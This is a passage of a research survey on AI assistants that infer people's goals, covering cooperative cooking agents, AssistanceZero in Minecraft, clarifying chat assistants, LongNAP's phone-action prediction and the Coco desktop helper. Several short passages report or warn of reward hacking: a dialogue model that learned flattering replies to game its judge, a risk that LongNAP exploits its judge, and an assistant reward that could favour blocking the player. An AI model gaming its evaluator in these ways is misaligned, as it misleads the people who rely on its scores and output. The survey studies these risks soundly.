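For that study, 119 people each played three four-minute games, one with each helper, in Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination. The team slowed the helpers down because people manage only three or four actions in the time the helpers take ten.

TALENTS achieved a significantly higher team score than both the best-response helper and GAMMA (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003 for differences among the three). The 166 degrees of freedom imply that about 86 people remained in this analysis after the researchers removed inactive players. About 64 people answered the questionnaires. They rated TALENTS above the best-response helper for fluency and trust, but not significantly above GAMMA.

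This is much stronger evidence than PALM has, because the helper worked with people even though none of the programs had learned from human games. However, the GAMMA helper in this study also trained without human games, so TALENTS has not been compared with the version of GAMMA that did best in Liang and colleagues' study.

### What partner modelling found in 2026

Several members of the TALENTS team went on to train a separate helper for each type. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) groups partners by how well they cook together. If two pairs of programs each score 200, but only 100 after swapping partners, their similarity is 0.5. With a new partner, the system predicts intentions such as "pick up an onion" and chooses the helper for the group whose predictions best fit the partner's behaviour. In tests where all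 the partners were programs, this matched or beat a single helper in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when players could see only part of the kitchen.

A helper can recognise what its partner is doing and still respond poorly. For example, one that plans with a language model may correctly infer that its partner is fetching a dish, then fetch one itself. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a Bayesian estimate of the partner's current task and interrupting the helper's plan only when the partner's actions contradict that estimate. Simpler interruption rules achieved similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game.

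*PopGen* (2026) illustrates suitable responses to different partners by counting who does which job. With a partner that only loads and starts the pots, its helper served 8.1 soups per game and put in almost no onions. With a partner that only fetches and serves, it put in 5.2 onions and served nothing. A helper trained with copies of itself never put an onion in a pot with either partner, and it did almost nothing with the second. PopGen's helper did much worse with a partner that loads the pots but doesn't start them, serving only 0.7 soups.

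Predicting a partner's next task seems to help most when the partner is a person. Beiwen Zhang, Yongheng Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had a language model write the helper as a readable set of if-then rules. One part predicts the partner's next task, and another uses that prediction to choose an action. With programs as partners, the helper scored 35.4% above the average of its rivals, although the best rival was often close behind. The full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens when working with people, but a version whose actions didn't depend directly on the prediction did better in three of the five when working with programs, perhaps because the programs' behaviour is harder to predict.

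Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, gave their helper five or six distinct skills and trained it to choose among them based on its partner's behaviour. In tests with 24 people, the helper averaged 118 in the Cramped Room kitchen and 35 in Forced Coordination, while an earlier system with skills averaged 80 and 20. They report no margins of error for these averages and tested only one competing system with people.

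Other work drops assumptions that TALENTS relies on. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) deals with partners who walk out of the helper's sight, and its method did best of those compared in Counter Circuit. Patrick Zhang and colleagues changed the kitchen as well as the partner. Their helper, CECP, learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate the partner's move. In a study with 73 people, CECP outscored every rival in two kitchens it had never trained in, although most of the rivals had trained there. The team then examined CECP's internal representation and found that it reflected a partner's skill but not their detailed intentions.

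### How a person works and what they want

In all these games, the helper knows from the start what counts as success, because both players score when they deliver food. It doesn't know how its partner will go about it. In the wheelchair scene, by contrast, the robot doesn't know which outcome the person wants.

The simulated partners in TALENTS have their own preferences. One program, for example, gains points for washing plates. But the helper gets no reward for leaving the plates to that program. If the team would deliver more food with the helper at the sink, training favours sending the helper there, even when the partner's type shows that the partner prefers washing up. Similarly, a helper could predict perfectly that a person wants to practise chopping and still chop everything first. The questionnaires could reveal that the person was unhappy, but the answers aren't used in training.

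Fixed share would also work with other types. If each type were people with an itch in a different place, the weights would represent a belief about the person's goal, and the helper could still update them from the person's movements alone. But the helper would have to train on a different reward for each type, so the designers would need a list of possible goals, as in shared autonomy.

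## AssistanceZero: inferring an unseen building plan in Minecraft

AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, infers a person's plan for a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The person's goal could be any of more than $10^{400}$ plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

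The player sees the plan as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant sees only the building site and what the player does there, and the two cannot talk. The site has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block. At each step, the player and assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every location and block type separately gives over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The plans come from houses that people built for an earlier dataset, and the team kept some back for testing.

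Player and assistant share one reward. Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the site $s$ into the plan $\theta$. If $s'$ is the site after both have acted, the reward is

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta).$$

A correct block therefore earns 1 and a mistake costs 1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would penalise correct blocks.)

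### Why trial and error failed

The team first tried PPO, which also helps train PALM's policy. Agents trained with PPO easily learned to build houses when they could see the plan, but a PPO-trained assistant that couldn't see it contributed nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of an untrained assistant's blocks are correct and the rest land in cells that the plan leaves empty. Each block then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while doing nothing earns 0. The assistant therefore learns to do nothing before it learns what the player's behaviour reveals about the plan. The shared reward makes learning even harder because it also depends on the player's own blocks.

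The best version of PPO built 7% of the house. It had an extra training signal for choosing the right kind of block, and its reward counted only the assistant's own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by stopping the player from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

### A network with four outputs

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. Tree search simulates many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. In chess, the rules determine what each move does and who wins. In the building game, the assistant doesn't know what the player will do next or which blocks are correct, so it has to predict both. Its network reads the history $h$ of the game so far and has four outputs:

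- The policy $\pi(a^R \mid h)$ gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value $V(h)$ estimates the total reward still to come.
- The plan estimate $p(\theta \mid h)$ gives, for every cell, the probability of each of the ten possible contents.
- The action prediction $p(a^H \mid h)$ gives a probability for each action the player might take next.

The plan estimate makes the huge number of goals manageable because it needs only 11,000 numbers, ten for each of 1,100 cells, instead of a probability for every possible house. However, it treats the cells as independent. If a wall could be either all stone or all wood, the estimate can't represent that the blocks must match, only that each has a 50% chance of being stone. A new observation can still change the estimates for many cells at once.

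The search uses these outputs as follows:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have scored well so far and actions that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the player from the action prediction.
3. It works out what the site would look like and calculates the expected reward from the plan estimate.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet explored, uses the value output to estimate the rest, and updates the scores of the actions that led there.

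During training, the search runs 100 such simulations for each move, and the assistant mostly takes the action that the search tried most often. Each output then learns from its own correct answer. With $\pi_{\text{search}}$ for the probabilities that come out of the search and $G$ for the discounted reward that actually followed, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi) + 0.01\,(V - G)^2 - 3\log p(\theta \mid h) - \log p(a^H \mid h).$$

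The last term is next-action prediction. A further KL penalty keeps the plan estimate close to the network's earlier estimates. Without this penalty, the network overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently, and the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%.

AssistanceZero avoids PPO's difficulty by separating prediction from action, so its estimate of the plan improves even while the assistant stands still. The prediction is trained against the true plan at every step of every game, so the assistant doesn't have to place wrong blocks to learn where the right ones go. Once the estimate is good enough, the search finds block placements with a positive expected reward, and the policy learns to make them.

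Prediction alone was not enough. When the team added a plan-prediction task to the best PPO version, its share of the building dropped from 7% to 3%. The search matters mainly in training, where it gives the policy better actions to copy. Turning it off during play did not change the results.

AssistanceZero also needed memory. Its network can retain information from the whole game, whereas PALM's encoder starts afresh from four steps each time. A version without memory built nothing useful, even though its input still showed which player had last changed each cell.

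### One block too many

Laidlaw and colleagues show a game in which the assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helps break the rest.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network at first gives each cell in the top row a 20% chance of being empty in the plan. Breaking a block there has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the assistant doesn't break any. Then the player breaks a block in the row. Players rarely break blocks that belong to the house, so the network raises the probability that this cell should be empty. If most walls in the training houses have level tops, it also raises the probability for the neighbouring cells, say to 90%. Breaking a block there now has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant clears the row.

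The network learned to change its estimate this way by predicting the plans of many simulated games, without a programmed rule for corrections. If the player was only making a gap for a window, the same inference might lead the assistant to take down part of a good wall, and the player would have to correct it again.

### Simulating the player

The assistant needs a simulated human to train with, and the team compared eight. Two learned to build by maximising the reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learned by imitating five people in 18 recorded games. The people built alone in half of the games and with an experienced Minecraft player in the other half. One imitator learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18.

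The remaining three combined each imitator with tree search, using a method called piKL. The search looks for actions that make progress on the house but starts from the imitator's probabilities, so it favours actions that a person might take. The team adjusted the balance between search and imitation until the simulated player built at about the speed of a real one.

The table shows the models that learned from all 18 games and the two reward-based ones. The prediction error is the average of $-\log p$ over the actions of real people building alone, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each action. The last column gives the median number of blocks the simulated player had to place or break when an assistant trained with each model was tested with all eight models. Without an assistant, the median was 241.

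| Simulated player | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes | Player's actions with the resulting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 212 |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 201 |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% | 182 |
| Real people | | 80% | |

The reward-based players build far too efficiently, and real people often do things to which these models assign almost no probability. The imitator predicts people best, giving their actions a typical probability of about 15%, but its small errors add up over a game, so it builds much more slowly than people. Adding search to the imitator made its predictions slightly worse, but assistants trained with this simulated human performed better.

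Laidlaw and colleagues used the last of these models for their main comparison. The version that combined search with only the assisted games gave an even lower median, 176, but was worse at predicting real players.

The piKL player plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so planning would not lead it to place a block as a signal, as the person in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip example would. Any signalling it does must be copied from the people it imitates.

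Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a robot can become impossible to correct if it assumes that people act as though alone. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. For shape A, the person's next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 25%. If the person puts the block at the side, Bayes' rule raises that to

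$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4,$$

so the robot still finishes shape B. A block on top also leads to B. A person who wants A has no action that would prevent the mistake, however rational the robot believes them to be.

The solution is for the robot to assume that the person chooses blocks with the robot's interpretation in mind. Someone who wanted B would then put the block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, this assumption lets the robot identify the goal in one step. A person who isn't trying to signal anything could mislead such a robot, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the person can at least still steer it.

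Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how an assistant and a person could learn to coordinate over many rounds when the assistant sees only the person's actions. They compare total reward with 63% ($1 - 1/e$) of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which limits how far it applies to ordinary users.

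### Results with simulated players

The next table gives the results on houses that were not in the training data. The player's actions again include only placing and breaking blocks.

| Simulated player | Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |
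| Imitation with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Imitation with search | Next-action predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation with search | Imitator of an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 3% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26% |

With an AssistanceZero assistant, the imitation player took 21% fewer actions and the stronger player took 27% fewer, while more of the house got built. The test conditions were favourable because each AssistanceZero assistant worked with the same simulated player it had trained with.

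### Predicting an action and complementing it

Of the systems in this experiment, the next-action predictor in the table comes closest to having no representation of reward. The team generated 10,000 games with the imitation player, removed the plans and trained a network to predict the player's actions. When used as an assistant, the network takes an action if it predicts with high confidence that the player is about to take it, much like code autocomplete. It saved the player only 5 actions out of 245.

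When a player is laying the bottom row of a wall from left to right, placing the next block in the row is the easiest action to predict. If the assistant places that block, it saves the player one action at most, and the player may already have walked over to place it. The assistant would be more useful digging out the floor or starting on the opposite wall. This requires knowing what the finished house should look like, which a prediction of the next block doesn't provide.

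AssistanceZero also predicts the player's next action, but uses the prediction to plan its own actions. In one game, the player started a roof, and AssistanceZero continued it while the player worked on another part of the house.

The imitator of an expert helper is the same predictor, trained further on the experienced player's actions in the assisted games. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of chatbot training in which a model learns to copy good answers written by people. The imitator did no better than the plain predictor, even though the team tried 540 combinations of settings. But it had only nine games to learn from, so imitation might still work with much more data. The team didn't test RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge whether a single move, like a step to the left, is more helpful than another, like a step up.

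### Sixteen players

The team then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each built one house five times, starting with a practice round alone. They then built it once more alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with the fine-tuned imitator and once with an expert human player, in varying order. The participants didn't know which helper they had, and none of the helpers had seen the houses before.

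Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend about half a point or less on either side. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test), though the paper shows the size of the reduction only in a chart. They were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections.

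This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely with simulated players can help real ones, although the sample is small. The paper describes AssistanceZero as nearly as helpful as the expert, which is generous given a gap of 0.9 points. The study also tested only whether the assistant could infer a goal, since participants built an assigned house. People designing their own house might change their minds halfway through, and the assistant's training data includes no games that prepare it for that.

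### Where the reward enters

Training uses reward labels throughout, but they come from a program rather than human raters. The program can score every block because each training game has a known plan. These scores train the value output and guide the piKL player's search. The plan itself is the correct answer used to train the plan estimate. During play, the assistant receives neither the plan nor a score, so it relies on its own estimates.

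Unlike PALM, AssistanceZero learns to predict the hidden goal itself, the more direct target that Lambrechts and colleagues' work suggests. To do the same for the wheelchair scene, designers would need realistic examples of itches and of how people behave when they itch.

As in TALENTS, the reward leaves out preferences about who does which job, since a correct block earns 1 whoever places it.

Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a public version of the system that trains an updated assistant each time a user finishes a building, using a recording of the session. The finished building could serve as the missing plan, at least if the user built what they wanted. The announcement gives no measurements of how much the retraining helps.

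### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language-model assistants in the same way. Messages would replace blocks, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would see the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that has to succeed over a whole conversation would have a reason to ask what the user means. It would also gain less from fooling the user, because the judge knows the real task.

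*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses much of this approach. It extracts users' goals from real chat logs and trains assistants in simulated conversations of up to five turns, with a judge that knows the goal. It also examines why assistants trained with simulated users may do worse with real ones.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) questions the need for a separate judge. Small assistants trained on rewards from the simulated user met more of a checklist's requirements than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores. This result is somewhat at odds with Laidlaw and colleagues' reason for having a judge, that the user can be fooled. However, a checklist wouldn't necessarily expose an assistant that had learned to please its simulated user.

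Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that AssistanceZero's method can't be applied directly to conversations, because nobody can list all the possible messages and goals. Their system, REVOIR, needs no additional training. It uses a language model to generate a few guesses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's replies to estimate whether a question is worth asking.

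Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The right response scores 1, and any reply from the user subtracts 0.1. If the assistant has only one attempt, acting at once scores 0.6 on average and asking first scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it should ask. If the user can correct a wrong attempt, acting at once scores 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96 on average, so it should act without asking. The Minecraft player who breaks one block of the wall gives the assistant this kind of quick correction.

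In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR still depends on an estimated reward, because a language model or a formula scores each outcome against the guessed preferences, and all of its users were simulated.

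*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) is closer to real use. It trains assistants in simulation by hiding parts of a complete request from them, then tests them with people and measures the quality of the result and how much effort the conversation takes from the user.

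## LongNAP: predicting what people do next on their phones

LongNAP (Long-context Next Action Predictor) learned from recordings of everyday phone use, whereas the assistants described so far learned from simulated people or from a few hours of play or demonstration that researchers recorded for the purpose. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (March 2026), Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues trained it to predict what 20 people would do next on their phones. LongNAP predicts actions but doesn't assist the user, so it shows how well next-action prediction works with real people when no simulator supplies a reward.

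### Four weeks of screenshots

The recordings come from Screenomics, a research project that continuously collected screenshots from the phones of 257 adults. Shaikh and colleagues picked 20 participants who had used their phones for at least an hour every day between 16 March and 12 April 2021. These participants' 1.9 million screenshots cover 1,837 hours of phone use, including gaming, shopping, banking and messaging.

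Screenshots don't directly record what a person did, so the team wrote NAPsack, a program that turns recordings into descriptions of actions. It removes near-identical screenshots and sends the rest, 60 at a time, to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). The model describes each action in a short phrase, such as clicking a price pin on a property map. NAPsack described 359,219 actions, each covering about 15 seconds, without any work from the phones' owners.

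NAPsack's descriptions contain errors. To measure them, the team recorded three ten-minute sessions on one member's computer and corrected the descriptions by hand. A second language model then rated how well the original descriptions matched the corrected ones, from 0 to 1. The originals scored 0.70 when NAPsack had screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and 0.60 when it had only screenshots. The phone recordings contain only screenshots, so 0.60 is the more relevant figure. If the vision-language model regularly mistakes one app for another, LongNAP will learn to predict the wrong app.

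### Two notes and eight actions

LongNAP starts from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. It receives descriptions of a person's last 16 actions, which cover about four minutes, and the screenshots for the last two. It has to predict the next eight actions, or about two minutes. In the paper's example, a researcher has just read the reviews of a paper they wrote with others:

1. The model writes a short guess about what is going on, here that the person has received reviews and may revise the paper.
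2. A search program uses this guess as a query and retrieves up to five earlier notes about the same person. They might record that the person puts off writing, prefers the messaging app Slack and tends to share out work.
3. The model writes a second note that combines the guess with the retrieved notes: the person will message the coauthors to divide up the revisions.
4. It then predicts eight concrete actions, such as opening Slack and going to the research channel.
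5. The program adds the second note to the memory, together with the observations behind it.

The search ranks notes by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It also multiplies each note's rank score by $e^{-0.5d}$, where $d$ is the note's age in days. A day-old note keeps 61% of its score and a week-old note only 3%, so the search returns old notes mainly when nothing recent matches. During training, the first guesses shrank to about ten tokens (words or parts of words) and came to look like search queries, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube".

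### Notes in place of a latent code

Like the latent code in PALM and TALENTS, these notes summarise what the model has inferred about a person and feed into the next prediction. Anyone can read them, whereas nobody can tell from PALM's four numbers where the robot has inferred the itch to be. LongNAP can also reuse a note days later, while PALM's encoder starts afresh from four time steps. A single observation is enough to inform the next prediction without further training, such as when someone checks their calendar and sees a meeting at 2 p.m.

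Nothing places similar people's notes close together, as the KL term does for latent codes. The search matches words rather than meanings, so a query about a sofa could miss a note about a couch.

A more serious problem is that nothing checks whether the notes are true. Training favours notes that are followed by accurate predictions. If someone spends an hour looking at houses on a map, a note that they are moving for a new job and a note that they are getting divorced would predict the same clicks, so either could end up in the memory. Shaikh and colleagues leave the question of the notes' faithfulness for future work.

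An earlier system with the same first author as LongNAP shows how people could check a model's inferences about them. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote statements about a user, gave each a confidence score, and revised them as new evidence came in. Eighteen people judged statements drawn from their last 200 emails and found 76% of them correct, including all those with the highest confidence. When five people let the system watch their screens for five days, they judged 79% of its statements correct. In the email test, the system also mistook, with fairly high confidence, a phishing email for evidence of one participant's interests.

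### Waiting for the right answer

LongNAP trains on scores for its predictions. Once the person has taken their next eight actions, the judge, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares them with the prediction and gives it a score from 0 to 1. The model makes four attempts at each prediction, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO compares each score with the average. If the attempts score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, so GRPO makes the first attempt more likely in future and the last two less likely. Both notes count as part of the attempt, so the model also learns what to search for and what to write down. The memory keeps the second note from the best attempt.

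This signal would still be available after deployment, because people keep supplying the correct answers by using their phones. LongNAP could therefore still compute its whole objective, whereas PALM can compute only one of its three losses for a new patient. The team has released an online version, powerNAP, which trains continuously on its user's actions and never clears its memory, but they report no measurements of how well it adapts.

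The score is technically a reward but not a reward label, because it measures whether the prediction was accurate, not whether the outcome was good for the person. An evening that someone spends watching videos and later regrets is as good a training example as an evening well spent.

A judge's score can mislead even as a measure of accuracy. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small language model to predict the next line of a conversation. Training on a judge's score steadily raised that score, but it lowered the average log-probability the model gave to what people really said from −3.56 to −4.4. When the model wrote out its thoughts first, the figure fell to −10.2. The model had learned to write long, overly accommodating replies that the judge scored highly, but human raters never preferred them to the real ones.

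Gandhi and colleagues got better results by removing the judge and treating the written thoughts as a latent variable $z$. With $x$ for the conversation so far and $y$ for the real reply, they maximise the right-hand side of

$$\log p(y|x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z|x)}\big[\log p(y|x,z)\big].$$

This is the bound behind the variational autoencoder, except that the thoughts come from the model's own distribution $p(z|x)$ instead of a separate encoder. The two distributions in the KL term are then identical, so the term is zero. A thought is rewarded only if it makes the real reply more probable. The log-probability of the real reply rose to −1.24, compared with −1.72 for ordinary fine-tuning without thoughts, and raters preferred the model's reply to the real one about half the time.

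LongNAP's notes could be trained on the same objective, with the person's next actions in place of the reply, but Shaikh and colleagues used the judge and acknowledge that with longer training the model might learn to exploit it. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a partial safeguard. Its judge rates from 1 to 7 how human a simulated reply seems compared with a real one, and scores above 5 get the same reward as a 5, because a reply that seems much more human than a real person's has probably exploited the judge.

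### How often the predictions were right

In the main experiment, each of the 20 people had their own model, trained on their first two weeks of data (about 9,100 actions). The team used the third week to choose the best version of each model and the fourth to test it. The table compares LongNAP with fine-tuning, which trains Qwen to reproduce the descriptions of the next actions, and with models that were only prompted. Some of the prompts included relevant examples from the person's past.

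| Method | Judge's score | Wins in human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 79% |
| Gemini with past examples | 0.27 | 59% |
| Gemini | 0.26 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.21 | 30% |
| Qwen with past examples | 0.20 | 45% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 33% |

LongNAP had the highest score for each of the 20 people, though its scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two people at 0.46 used their phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. Gemini already scored 0.42 for this person, so LongNAP had little more to learn about their behaviour.

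A score of 0.5 means roughly that the predicted and real actions are the same, apart from some details or their order. LongNAP reached this with a single prediction in 17.1% of cases. When it made 20 predictions, at least one reached 0.5 in 36.3% of cases, but an assistant wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. It could, however, check how closely the 20 predictions agree. In the tenth of cases where they agreed most, a single prediction reached that score 25.9% of the time.

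Some of these misses are less serious than they sound. In one example, a person clicked eight price pins in a row on a property map. The model had predicted that they would scroll around the map, filter by price and open a listing, and this prediction scored only 0.20. The prediction was wrong about nearly every step but right that the person was looking for somewhere to live. That might be more useful to an assistant than knowing the next pin.

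The comparison in the judge's column is not quite fair, because LongNAP is the only method that trained on the judge's score. It could have gained its lead by learning what the judge scores highly, as Gandhi and colleagues' model did. The human comparisons are a check on this. Two members of the team made 300 comparisons, each time picking the prediction that better matched what a person had really done. They chose LongNAP 79% of the time, which is good evidence that its lead is real.

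However, the human raters disagreed with the judge about the weaker methods. They ranked fine-tuning last, while the judge ranked it above the other two versions of Qwen. The comparisons also show only which prediction is better, so they can't confirm that 17.1% of predictions were largely right. Raters from outside the team would have made the evidence stronger.

LongNAP is also not compared with a simpler baseline that only counts how often each activity occurs, so it's hard to tell how much of the 0.38 comes from people doing the same few things every day. *SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026), which turns screen recordings into readable models of how a person moves from one activity to the next, tests those models against such a baseline.

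### What the notes and the memory contribute

Shaikh and colleagues tested altered versions of LongNAP on five of the 20 people. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 without the written notes, to 0.32 without the retrieval of past notes, and to 0.34 when the training data came in random order. Retrieval improved the score considerably for three of the five people and made almost no difference for the other two.

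All these reduced versions still scored far above fine-tuning, which averaged about 0.20 for the same five people. Much of LongNAP's advantage over fine-tuning therefore seems to come from training on the judge's score, and less from the memory. This makes the human comparisons more important, but the team ran them only on the full version.

The team also trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, with a separate memory for each. This is the closest LongNAP comes to PALM's test with out-of-distribution humans. The model beat Gemini with past examples by 13% on average, but only tied with it for two of the five people. It scored between 0.21 and 0.31 for these five, while models trained on each of them individually had scored between 0.34 and 0.41, although on different test data. Training on the particular person appears to matter a great deal, but two weeks of recordings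 is a lot to ask compared with the 150 seconds that PALM uses to adapt.

### From prediction to help

The team released SleepWalk to show how a predictor could become an assistant. It passes LongNAP's predictions to a computer-use agent, a program that can click and type, which carries them out. SleepWalk is only a demonstration, and the paper doesn't measure whether it saved people time or whether they liked it.

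Acting on LongNAP's predictions might not help users much. The next-action predictor in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment saved the player almost no work. LongNAP looks about two minutes ahead, which leaves more room to be useful, but its mistakes could also do more harm, since a message sent to the wrong coauthor is harder to undo than a misplaced block, which the player can remove in one action.

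Accurate predictions can be unhelpful too. Shaikh and colleagues note, for example, that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them do it. Suppose LongNAP's memory contains a note that this person watches ice cream videos when they should be writing. The next time they open a draft, the most accurate prediction may be that they will switch to the videos, and SleepWalk would then open the videos for them. This could happen even if training worked as intended, because it rewards the model for matching habits, which can differ from what the person would prefer. The team suggests asking people about their values and steering the predictions accordingly, which would mean relying on more than observed behaviour.

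Gumbo, the 2025 system's assistant, uses the statements about a person to suggest and attempt useful tasks. One participant had put off listening to a podcast that their adviser recommended, and Gumbo produced an outline linking it to their research. The participant said the links were worthless, but the nudge got them to listen and then work for hours. A next-action predictor trained on this person's past would probably have predicted that they would keep putting it off.

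Gumbo could also respect preferences about who does which job, which the rewards in TALENTS and AssistanceZero don't include. Gumbo had recorded that another participant enjoys planning trips, so it offered a few ideas for their honeymoon instead of a complete plan. Participants rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two of the five wanted to keep using it. But about a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed in execution, and some arrived after the person had finished the task. The participants were also acquaintances of the team or friends of acquaintances, so they may have been generous.

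### Learning when to step in

*Proactive Computing* (2026) calls moving from prediction to action the central challenge for systems of this kind, because they also have to decide whether stepping in would be useful and acceptable. The simplest solution is to ask the user, as the phone agent described in *Act2Intention* (2026) does. It predicts the user's next intention while the phone is asleep, shows a suggestion when the phone wakes up, and carries it out only if the user accepts.

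Researchers also need to know when people wanted help, which they can't determine from a recording of actions alone. *GUIDE* (2026) contains 67.5 hours of screen recordings of novices thinking aloud as they work in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. Researchers can therefore compare a system's guesses about what the novices intended, and whether they needed help, with what the novices said.

In *Deep Personalization* (November 2026), Shao, Bian and colleagues extended this approach by using the user's reactions to train the assistant. Their desktop assistant, Coco, watches the screen, keeps written notes about the user (with the method from the 2025 system) and decides at each moment whether to offer help. Coco counts an offer as right if the user accepts it and wrong if the user dismisses it. To avoid learning to stay silent, it also looks back for moments when the user got stuck, repeated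 the same operation or asked an AI for help, and counts these as missed opportunities. It then revises its own instructions.

Ten people used Coco for a week during their normal work. Shao and colleagues measured it with an F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + d + m},$$

where $a$ is the number of suggestions the user approved, $d$ the number they rejected and $m$ the number of times they had to ask for help themselves. With five of each, the score would be 0.5. The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten people received no suggestion that they found helpful, and all six later did.

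One member of the team also examined what Coco had learned about them. By the second day, it treated any visible "TODO" as a reason to offer help. By the fifth, it offered help only when the person was filling in the "TODO", and not when they were scrolling through to check the document. The two situations can look nearly the same in a screenshot, so the difference would have been hard to learn without the user's reactions.

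This is better evidence of usefulness than LongNAP has, but the study had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't adapt, so some of the improvement may come from people getting used to it. Approving a suggestion also doesn't show that it saved time. Coco also uses reward labels, since a thumbs-up or a dismissal rates the help, even if it takes the user only a click. These ratings don't solve the procrastination problem, because a procrastinator may well approve of a suggested video. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable behaviour, and recommend that users be able to inspect, correct and reset what the system has learned.

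### Privacy

A month of screenshots can reveal someone's bank balance, health, relationships and working habits. The LongNAP team trained its models on secure servers and kept a separate memory for each person. They used Gemini to describe the screenshots, through a Google service that their university had approved for health data. Few individuals could arrange similar protections at home. Running everything on the user's own machine would avoid the need for them, and Coco shows that this is becoming practical. Its observer, which includes a 9-billion-parameter language model, ran on a single consumer graphics card, and the recordings never left the participants' devices.

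People may also give up more privacy than they intend to. One of the five participants in the Gumbo study said they would never have installed Gumbo without knowing and trusting the researcher. Yet two participants sometimes forgot that it was observing them, and several began offering it more data once they saw that this improved the suggestions.

Commercial products now collect the same kind of data. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Computer History, which gives ChatGPT a timeline of what someone does in selected Mac apps and websites. Ben (2026) reports in *ChatGPT kann sich künftig merken, was ihr am Mac macht* that it can recognise recurring workflows and suggest automating them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* that it records clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps, and stores its memory files unencrypted. OpenAI doesn't offer the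 feature in the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area.

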